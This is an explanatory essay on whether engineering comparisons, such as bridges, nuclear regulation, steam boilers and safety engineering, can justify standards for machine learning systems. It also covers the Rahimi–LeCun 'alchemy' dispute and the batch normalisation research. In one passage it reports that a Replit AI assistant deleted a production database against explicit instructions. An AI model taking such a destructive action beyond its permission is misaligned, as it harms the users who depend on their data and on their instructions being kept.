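# Do engineering concepts apply to machine learning?

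## Arguing from engineering to machine learning

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. People arguing about whether such systems are safe very often reason from engineered systems such as bridges, aircraft, rockets and reactors, which have a longer record and which most of the public trusts. For example, Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" around the release of the most advanced models. Others reply that a trained model is so unlike a reactor that nothing follows from the comparison. Both sides need a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

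One argument from engineering to machine learning is that no company should release an AI model because it got a good average score on a set of tests, since no authority opens a bridge to traffic for that reason.

### Models, training and test scores

The "model" in this argument is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation built from many simple steps. Each step multiplies some numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to later steps. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. Developers choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the network's output is far from the wanted one, and training is the search for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small:

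L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, yᵢ is the desired output, and ℓ is the loss on that example. An algorithm finds a small change to each parameter that would lower L, makes these changes, and repeats the process many times. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. If they connect it to tools that let it edit files or send messages, it becomes an agent.

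Developers check the result on a test set, made up of examples not used in training. The average test score is the fraction of these examples that the model gets right. It estimates how well the model will do on further examples of the same sort.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that AI agents should be evaluated more like aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. It says that evaluations of agents focus on the average success rate, while certification in those industries requires a system to behave consistently, degrade predictably under stress and keep its failures within bounds. One of the paper's measures shows what an average can hide. It averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent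 with an even chance at every task scores close to 0, given enough runs. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it. The average also counts a formatting error and a deleted file as one failure each. The paper's tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

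### How philosophers judge an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar domain that an argument starts from the source, and the domain it draws a conclusion about the target. Here the source is bridges and the target is AI models. The arguer lists features that the two share, points to a further feature of the source, and infers that the target has it too, or has something like it. In the bridge argument, the shared features are that people rely on the thing and that a single failure can do great harm. The inferred feature is that good average performance is not enough to justify putting it into use.

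Arguments of this form are never conclusive, and many are worthless. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge them, although John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do too. Surface differences, however, need not weaken an argument. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The bridge argument therefore doesn't fail just because a bridge is made of steel and a model is made of numbers.

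In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out the usual way of analyzing analogies, using terms partly borrowed from John Maynard Keynes. The accepted similarities between the source and the target are the positive analogy, and the accepted differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

| | Bridge (source) | AI model (target) |
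|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | People rely on it; one failure can do great harm | The same, in many uses |
| Negative analogy | Engineers calculate stresses from known materials and a known layout | No comparable calculation covers everything a large model may meet |
| Neutral analogy | Tests and calculation together put a limit on the worst case | Unknown |
| Inferred feature | A good average does not justify opening it | A good average does not justify releasing it |

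Critics of engineering comparisons argue that engineering has more features that machine learning lacks. They most often cite determinism (the same input and starting state always give the same output), mechanistic explanation (explaining a system's behaviour by its parts, what they do and how they are organised) and the safety factor (the load at which a part fails divided by the load it was designed to carry). It is not obvious that engineering always has these features, or that machine learning always lacks them.

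Hesse set three conditions on a good analogical argument. The two domains must have observable similarities, the relations inside the source must be causal, and no essential property or causal relation of the source may turn out to be among the known differences between the domains. Her example of the last condition is the analogy between heat and a fluid, which physicists long used and which became unacceptable, on her view, once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The bridge argument largely meets these conditions. Anyone can observe that both bridges and machine learning systems fail and that people suffer when they do. A bridge that collapses under one lorry kills people however many lorries it carried before, and the thousand files an agent edited correctly do not restore the database it then deleted. Machine learning's lack of a calculation of stresses is a large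 difference, but it plays no part in how these failures cause harm. Whether it is "essential" is harder to say, because Hesse never defined the word. The encyclopedia objects that what is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw, so no one can judge an analogy apart from its use.

Paul Bartha built that complaint into his own account. (He also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, so its criticisms of his rivals come from an interested party.) He requires a prior association, which is an explicit link within the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. He also requires potential for generalisation, which means that no known difference between the source and the target may break that link in the target. For example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with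 a fixed surface area. We can judge the guess by checking whether anything the proof for rectangles uses is missing in three dimensions.

The harm a bridge can do depends on its worst failures, which an average does not show, so a good average cannot be enough for a bridge. This argument does not apply to a model whose failures all do little harm and are easy to undo, such as one that recommends films. For that kind of model, a good average may be enough.

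A more ambitious argument is that because engineers can establish before a bridge opens that it will stand, developers can establish before release that a model will behave well. The source, target and shared features are the same as before, but the link now depends on the mechanics of known materials, which the target lacks (see the table's second row). This argument therefore fails Bartha's test, while the modest one passes, which seems right.

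John Norton thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that an analogical inference is good when a particular fact about both systems licenses it, and that we find out how good it is by investigating that fact. One of his engineering examples is a hot gas flowing through a pipe, which loses momentum to friction and heat to the walls. According to the Reynolds analogy, the two losses are proportional, f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Heat transfer is hard to measure, so engineers infer it from friction, which is easy to measure. They learned from measurements that the inference holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow of any kind.

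By Norton's standard, the bridge argument rests on a general fact about averages, that a mean does not fix the worst case. This is as true of exam marks as of bridges. The bridge is then little more than an illustration, as the earth was when Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from the way its bright spots grew; he could have used any uneven body turning under a lamp. The argument still needs evidence that the model in question can fail badly in the use in question. Rabanser and colleagues mention such a failure, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. The encyclopedia objects that Norton's approach helps less when the common fact is itself in doubt. It often is in disputes about machine learning, where people disagree about whether a record of passed tests limits future failures in a language model as it does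 in a bridge.

### Suggesting, predicting and setting standards

The conclusion of the bridge argument is about what should be done, not how a model will behave. People use analogies for different purposes, and much of the disagreement over engineering comparisons comes from confusing these purposes.

Some people use engineering only as a source of ideas about machine learning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) holds that the established methods of reliability engineering still apply to AI, but that "stress", "repair" and "exposure" need new interpretations. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether retraining or withdrawing a model counts as repairing it, and the decision may or may not prove useful. Differences between the two fields do little damage when the analogy is only meant to suggest ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and looked for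 musical patterns in the light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later explained the light entirely differently, but in the encyclopedia's account the failed comparison had supplied the expectations against which the new discoveries stood out. The risk is that a bad analogy becomes entrenched and researchers keep fitting their data to it.

An engineering example supports a factual prediction about a model only if the reason it holds in engineering also applies to the model. A bridge that has borne a forty-tonne lorry will, barring damage, bear a thirty-tonne one in the same place, because less weight means less stress. Nobody has found a quantity that orders a language model's tasks in that way, so the bridge gives us no reason to expect that a model which has solved a hard problem will solve an easier one, however many other features bridges and models share. Rabanser and colleagues test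 separately whether an agent copes when a user writes "end my plan" where another wrote "cancel my subscription", a change that wouldn't confuse a human clerk.

Using an analogy to set a standard is different again, and courts have long experience of it. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the maker could foresee the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. Ginger beer and lifts have almost nothing physically in common, but the reason for the duty was present in both cases. The principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman who had been able to inspect it and knew of its defects, because that reason was absent. So a difference between two cases defeats this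 use of an analogy if it removes the reason for the standard, but not if it merely makes the standard hard to meet.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) relies on this point in *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He grants that developers cannot make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, and he blames the technology they chose. He compares them to an aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred giant birds to carry passengers. In tests, the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders cannot give the regulator evidence of safety, and in Russell's view that is their problem. Without anything like aircraft mechanics, they have no basis for predicting that the birds will fly safely, but the regulator can still require them to show it before the birds carry passengers.

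In more recent remarks to NDTV, reported in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell cites medicines alongside aeroplanes. This strengthens his argument, because regulators approve medicines on the results of trials, sometimes with only a partial account of how the drug works. Regulators could therefore require evidence before release without requiring an engineer's calculation. Developers can still object that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. That objection is serious, but it depends on a ban's drawbacks and what it would prevent, and the differences between models and aircraft do not settle it.

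Russell's numbers are weaker than the standard he argues for, which can be accepted without them. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, while some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and some of their engineers put it at 60 or 70. He concluded that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", but dividing his figures gives a factor of one to seven million. He also compared a yearly limit for one plant with guesses about the whole future of a technology.

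### The nuclear analogy in practice

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. It groups them by problem: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last has much to do with engineering. The writers reviewed are mostly well aware of how AI differs from nuclear technology: it is software and spreads easily, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, it has uses across the economy, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

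Hatz mainly finds that many uses of the analogy still work despite these differences, because the writers don't want a template to copy. Some borrow concepts. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to rivals who could each sabotage the other's AI projects. Others cite 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have seriously discussed schemes of that size before. Hatz is right that analogies used this way, as sources of ideas, need little similarity between the things compared.

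Hatz puts cautionary lessons in the same class, but only some of them rest on differences between the two cases. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects physical material, whereas AI is largely intangible, so a copy of the agency would probably not work. But Hatz also cites Toby Ord, who argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. This is a factual prediction from a single case. The argument works only if AI laboratories resemble wartime Los Alamos in whatever made the secrets leak, and it is open to every doubt that Bartha or Norton would raise.

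The same tests apply to proposals that governments control advanced computer chips as they control uranium. Uranium controls rely on the fact that nobody can build a bomb without fissile material, which is physical and which inspectors can detect. Chips are physical too, and few firms make them. But Hatz reports two differences that advocates of chip controls concede. Chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive. And once somebody releases a trained model's parameters, other people can have the model without repeating the training, which has no direct nuclear parallel. The first difference weakens the argument from uranium to chips, and the second could defeat it for any model already released.

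Standard-setting appears mainly in the work on domestic regulation. One proposal borrows the principle of affirmative safety from nuclear regulation, which requires the developer to show that certain risks stay below a preset threshold. Hatz finds this part of the literature quite optimistic, but she cannot determine from her method whether the optimism is justified, because she selected works that already drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations from it. The principle gives a reason to ask developers for such a demonstration, but it does not establish that they can produce one.

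## Whether machine learning is already engineering

In the bridge argument, engineering and machine learning are separate fields. Some researchers reject this premise because they think machine learning is already engineering, while others think it is not engineering yet. The two groups argued publicly in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

### Alchemy or engineering

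Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the conference's prize for an older paper of lasting influence. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited alchemists with real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. In his view, machine learning researchers likewise have methods that work but often cannot explain why, and they now use these methods in systems that govern healthcare and could influence elections. He wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". *Google AI Expert*, a news article on the dispute, quotes his concession that alchemy is good enough for a photo-sharing service.

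Rahimi and Recht explained a week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. Many listeners had taken them to be demanding more mathematics. Researchers had come to call work "empirical" if a method beat a benchmark (a standard test that everyone reports scores on) or if they had tried things until something worked. Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and said they were not asking anyone to innovate more slowly.

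They also complained that researchers adjust the design of a network until their usual training algorithm can fit it. If somebody then swaps in an algorithm that lowers the training error faster, the network may do worse on new data, because its designers had unintentionally fitted it to the old algorithm. An engineer expects to be able to replace a part with a better one. In the addendum, they called this failure to separate the network's design from the training algorithm "the bane of good engineering". They also withdrew part of one of the talk's examples, a model that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero, so this was an ordinary bug. They kept two other examples, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order had led training to a very different solution.

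Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the talk in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He argued that inventors have almost always built things before anyone had the theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared blaming machine learning for its lack of theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out its theoretical limits. He gave the same answer in 2018: "It's not alchemy, it's engineering. Engineering is messy" (*Science*, reproduced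 in MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, 2018).

LeCun feared a repeat of the period when researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years. He wrote that they did so largely because nobody could prove that training would converge on a solution, and that they turned to weaker methods that came with proofs. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. This is a good argument against banning unexplained methods from research, but Rahimi had not proposed a ban. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up. He said the problem was teaching, because newcomers meet whole models and never the small building blocks, and he asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems".

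LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would ever be found, just as nobody has a general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity or for the solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He may be right about theorems, but his doubt does not apply to the request for simple experiments. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels because they cannot solve those equations by hand. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) accepts LeCun's point for people with a practical goal, but defends searching under the street light for people who want to understand a terrain, who do well to start with the part they can see and work outwards.

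### Bridges before civil engineering

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, took a third position in his essay "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", which he published on Medium in 2018 (Computing Community Consortium 2018) and in a journal the following year. Jordan agrees with LeCun that building comes first. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and he thinks they are now building large systems out of data, algorithms and human decisions in the same way. But some of those early bridges collapsed and killed people, and Jordan concludes that the engineering discipline for today's systems has yet to be created.

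Jordan's main example comes from his own family. An ultrasound scan of his unborn child showed white spots near the heart, and a geneticist told the parents that these were a marker for Down syndrome and sharply raised the risk. Jordan traced the claim to a British study done about ten years earlier on a machine with a lower resolution, and he concluded that the spots on the newer machine were probably noise. The geneticist then recalled that such diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The couple declined a follow-up test that carried some risk of miscarriage, and the child was born healthy. Jordan reasoned that other parents must have received the same false alarm and chosen the test.

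The statistics in this story were simple enough for anybody to understand. The people involved lacked a practice of recording where a number came from and checking whether it still applied after the equipment changed. So Jordan's complaint differs from Rahimi's, and a complete theory of neural networks would not resolve it. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, supports Jordan's call for an engineering discipline for fields that work with data and learning, and singles out his demand that their systems "should be built to work as claimed".

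LeCun and Jordan therefore disagree partly about what "engineering" means. LeCun uses the word for making things that work, while Jordan reserves it for a body of principles that lets people predict what will work. Watt was an engineer in LeCun's sense, but he was one in Jordan's sense only if he knew such principles.

### What steam engineers had instead of thermodynamics

LeCun's dates are right. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Watt patented his improved design in 1769. Carnot published his analysis of the most work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists put thermodynamics into its modern form only around 1850.

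The claim that artefacts precede their theory depends, though, on which theory one picks. Radio came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which had predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, years before anyone built an electronic one. Even Newcomen's engine used an effect that seventeenth-century experimenters had already shown. It condensed steam beneath a piston, and the pressure of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. (How much Newcomen knew of those experiments is uncertain.)

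Watt, too, used more than trial and error. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow, he measured its steam consumption and found that each stroke used several times the volume of the cylinder. Most of the steam went into reheating the metal, which a jet of cold water cooled on every stroke. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Finding a fault by measurement and tracing it to one part looks much like the simple experiments that Rahimi asked for, which makes Watt an awkward example for LeCun.

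The failures were mostly burst boilers. Watt distrusted high-pressure steam and kept to low pressures. Richard Trevithick used high-pressure steam, and in 1803 one of his engines exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. He blamed careless operation, but he gave later engines a second safety valve that the operator could not adjust, and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler ran dry. In the United States, boiler explosions on steamboats killed thousands of people over the following decades. One of several explanations was that hot iron split the water and released explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such ideas with government money and rejected the hydrogen theory. Congress did not pass a strict law until 1852. The law required inspectors to test boilers under pressure and to license the engineers who ran them. Even so, in 1865 the boilers of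 the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded, and more than a thousand people died.

None of these remedies came from thermodynamics, which engineers use to calculate how much work to expect from a given amount of heat. To keep a boiler from bursting, people needed to know how strong the iron was, how high the pressure rose and what a tired operator might do, and they learned this from experiments, pressure tests and accidents. So the history does not show that a general theory must come before use, or that use without understanding was acceptable. Before Congress required the tests, passengers relied on boilers that nobody had properly investigated, and many of them died.

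### Batch normalisation

Rahimi's talk used a particular method as an example of something that works without anyone knowing why. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy had introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, a network processes its examples in small batches. For each unit in a layer, the method takes the unit's outputs y over the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then rescales the result with two numbers, γ and β, which the network learns:

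ŷ = (y − μ)/σ,  z = γŷ + β

Ioffe and Szegedy found that batch normalisation let a leading image classifier of the time reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They reasoned that because each layer takes its inputs from the layer before, a change to the earlier layer during training forces the later one to adapt to a new distribution of inputs. They called this "internal covariate shift" and held that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

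Most researchers accepted the explanation, and more than 6,000 papers had cited the method by the time Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first was a plain network without batch normalisation, and the second had it. The third also had it, but they added random noise after each normalised layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, which restored the instability that the method supposedly removes. If the explanation were right, the third version should have lost most of the benefit. Instead, it trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first, although its layers had less stable inputs than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain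 network stopped it from training at all.

A defender could reply that a shifting mean and spread is the wrong measure of the shift, so the researchers also tried one closer to what training does. They computed the gradient for a layer (the direction and size of the change that would most raise its loss) before and after updating all the earlier layers, and counted the difference as the shift. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it. The result was clearest in a 25-layer network built only from linear steps. The version without batch normalisation had almost no shift throughout, while in the normalised version the gradients before and after the updates were nearly unrelated. The normalised version still trained far better.

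Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Each step of training follows the slope of the loss downwards, and if the slope changes abruptly just beyond the starting point, a long step goes wrong. In the networks with batch normalisation the slope stayed a good guide for longer (the difference was close to a hundredfold early in training), so training could take longer steps. They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, and ĝ the same list once the layer has batch normalisation. Then

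‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢŷᵢ)²]

The two subtracted terms are squares, so they cannot be negative. When γ is no larger than σ, the slopes therefore cannot get steeper, and they usually get gentler. When γ is larger than σ, the bound does not guarantee this, so *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) claims the smoothing effect only "in certain situations".

The negative result is better supported than the new explanation. The noise experiment can be interpreted without a theory, though the main tests used only one type of image network and the linear networks. Rival explanations of the benefit soon appeared. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to training the length and direction of the weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, that the method steers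 very deep networks towards their shallower paths early in training.

Researchers could keep using batch normalisation when its explanation failed, because the evidence that it sped up training did not depend on the explanation. To that extent the case supports LeCun. But researchers also use explanations to decide what to try next. Santurkar and colleagues tested other ways of normalising, which left the layers' inputs shifting more than in a network without normalisation. These worked about as well, and one of them did better on the linear networks. Anyone who believed the original explanation would have had no reason to try them. Researchers also need an explanation when they rely on a method in new conditions. Its record of success supports using it in conditions similar to the old ones, but they have to know why it worked to judge which conditions are similar.

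Engineering has results of this kind too. Carnot derived his limit on steam engines while treating heat as a fluid that is never used up, and physicists kept the limit after they abandoned the fluid. So a wrong explanation does not show that a field is alchemy. But thousands of researchers used the method for three years before anyone published a simple test of the standard account of it, and that does count against machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, treats this as a habit of the field, in which authors offer a speculation and later papers repeat it as fact. In the field's favour, the test came within months of Rahimi's talk, and the paper reporting it cites the talk and thanks Rahimi and Recht for comments.

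### The proposed reforms and practice in 2026

By then the critics had specific proposals, several of which appear in MindBlog's extract. In an ablation study, researchers remove the parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. This matters because a new method usually includes several changes at once, and Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors credit a clever new design with gains that came from careful tuning. In a "sliced analysis", researchers break a score down to see whether a gain in one area came with a loss in another. Recht wanted more toy problems, small enough that an experiment can settle a question. *Google AI Expert* adds basic "sanity tests" on an algorithm's results. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind, another AI company, blamed the incentives, since a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it helped explain how the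 algorithm worked.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post written in the week of the talk, sensibly accepts methods that nobody can explain but objects to careless evaluation of them. Researchers run many versions of an experiment and report the one that looks best, which is like running many statistical tests and publishing the one that succeeded. Suppose somebody tests 100 versions of a system on 100 sample questions each, and every version would get 70 percent of all possible questions right. If the scores vary independently, the best version will score about 81 percent by luck alone.

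That problem has since spread to language models. Developers now use programs to search through many wordings of a model's instructions and keep the one that scores best. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that when the search reuses a benchmark's questions, the winning score may not show how well the system will do on new ones, and they offer a correction. Rabanser and colleagues' complaint about average scores suggests that sliced analysis isn't routine either, at least for agents. Neither paper counts how many researchers follow good practice, and ablations may well be more common than they were in 2017. But the fact that researchers still write papers urging careful evaluation suggests that it isn't yet standard.

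### Understanding before reliance

LeCun still holds that a useful model need not explain anything. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he recommends machine learning to scientists partly because it can predict quickly and accurately where no explanation is available. He also mentions a use in which lives are at stake, the automatic emergency brakes that cars in Europe must have. These brakes rely on neural networks to recognise what is in front of the car, and LeCun credits them with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions.

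If that figure is right, it is a better argument than the steam engine, because it offers a measured result in place of the missing explanation. But the brake does one narrow job, a driver is still there if it fails to act, and collisions are common enough to count. Many systems lack these advantages. LeCun is less confident about language models. He says developers can train them on the common questions, but people will always ask others, and a model that seemed very clever can answer those with nonsense.

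All three positions allow people to invent things they do not yet understand. LeCun, Rahimi and Recht all want more understanding, but they disagree about whether it must come before other people rely on the invention. Rahimi and Recht think it must when the stakes are high, as in healthcare and elections, but not for a photo-sharing service. LeCun would accept good measured results in place of an explanation, even for a car's brakes. Jordan wants principles that cover the whole system, including the people and equipment around the algorithm, because his family received a false alarm from a method that everyone understood.

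## The case for applying safety engineering to AI

Jordan wants an engineering discipline that doesn't exist yet. Others think a good part of it already exists as safety engineering. Safety engineers look for ways a product or plant could hurt people, then change its design or how people run it to make harm less likely. Airliners show what this work can achieve. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), on using machine learning where failures can kill, calculates from 2022 figures that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

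Some people want to apply safety engineering's techniques to AI, and look for machine learning's counterpart to a fuse or a safety valve. Others want to apply its view of systems, in which an accident depends on how parts, people and organisations work together. The two proposals need separate arguments, because a technique may depend on physical facts about the machines it was invented for.

### Four strategies and their counterparts

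In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney matched four general safety engineering strategies with machine learning methods. He starts from a definition of safety in the engineering literature. An outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, and making a system safer means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected severity of harm when we know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including not knowing the probabilities.

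Training deals only with risk. It lowers the average loss on the training examples, L(θ), and as the number of examples grows, this average approaches the expected loss on new ones:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here E stands for the average over every case that could arise, weighted by its probability. The result holds only if all the examples, old and new, come independently from one unchanging distribution. Varshney points out four problems the result does not address. The training examples may come from a different population than the cases the model is used on. Even if they come from the right population, they may include no examples of some rare kind of case, and the model's output on such cases then depends on the type of model the developers chose, not on any data. A hospital may use the model on only a few patients, who can fare much worse than the long-run average. The loss usually measures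 how far a prediction is from the right answer, which may have little to do with how the error affects a person.

Varshney therefore divides applications into two types. In Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, errors do serious harm, and developers often cannot tell whether their data represent the people the model will be used on. In Type B applications, such as deciding how far to compress a video stream or which news story to put at the top of a web page, errors do little harm and developers can learn from billions of clicks. He thinks minimising average error is enough for Type B but not for Type A. This matches the exception for film recommendation models in the bridge argument.

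The line between the types is less clear than his examples suggest. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about how Instagram's algorithms affected teenage girls' mental health. Ranking posts looks like a Type B application, since no single choice of post matters much, but the effects can add up. A general-purpose language model belongs to both types, because one person asks it for a limerick and another asks about chest pains.

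The first of Varshney's four strategies is inherently safe design, in which engineers remove a hazard instead of guarding against it. Airship builders, for example, can avoid using hydrogen. In machine learning, he recommends using models simple enough for people to read and excluding any input that does not cause the outcome. The National Academies describe an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Somebody who could read the model's rule would see that it used snow and could remove that input. The model might then score worse on photographs like those it was trained on, where snow goes with bears, but it would be safer in summer. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, since the explanation is not the rule that the model uses. By that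 standard, no large neural network is inherently safe. The term is also too strong for readable models, because an airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire, but a readable model that ignores snow can still mistake a bear for a dog.

Engineers also keep safety reserves by designing parts to carry more than the expected load. The machine learning equivalent is to choose a model whose errors stay tolerable under the worst of several assumptions about the data, even if another model has a lower average error. Varshney says that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error.

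A system with a safe-fail mechanism does no harm when it stops working. Varshney's examples are fuses, the dead man's switch on a train and the safety valve on a boiler. The counterpart in machine learning is the "reject option", in which a model that cannot answer confidently passes the case to a person. It usually does this when a case lies close to the boundary between categories. That makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because cases near the boundary are ambiguous. Where there are no examples, the model has little basis for placing the boundary, and a very strange case may lie far from it and so not be rejected. Varshney therefore recommends sending every rare combination of features to a person.

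This strategy shows why each technique has to pass Bartha's test separately. A fuse works because the dangerous current itself melts the wire. No similar mechanism links an unfamiliar input to a model's uncertainty. According to the National Academies, a neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may represent a new kind of object exactly as it represents a familiar one and give no warning. Handing the case to a person also has limits. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system that acts within milliseconds has no time to do this and can only stop. People who only watch a machine also stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her while the safety driver, whose job was to step in, was not in a position to do so.

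Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney suggests creating software that warns inexperienced users when they are about to choose training data badly, and publishing code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. Such safeguards carry over to machine learning most easily because they act on people. In 2016 he could rely on the best algorithms being open source, but companies now keep the parameters and training data of many leading models private.

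Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) extended this kind of mapping in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, sorting about 300 papers under three strategies: building inherently safe models, improving performance and robustness, and detecting errors while the system runs. They cite an analysis of a car safety standard which found that about 40 percent of its software methods do not apply to machine learning models. The rest are at least candidates. Mohseni and colleagues say that their survey covers only the model's dependability, and that safety is a property of the whole system.

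### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of system safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations. She argues that accidents can happen even when no component fails. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors produced the signal that normally meant touchdown. The software responded as its specification required and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software had each worked as designed, so making any of them more reliable would not have saved the lander.

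On this view, engineers should start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. They then redesign the system so that a hazard cannot arise, or add controls that bring the system back to a normal state.

Kroll and colleagues apply this view to AI. They reject the idea that AI is so alien that people must reinvent safety from scratch. They define an AI system as a model in use, together with its data, the software around it, and the people and incentives that shape it. They conclude that such systems "are not so novel nor resistant to assessment".

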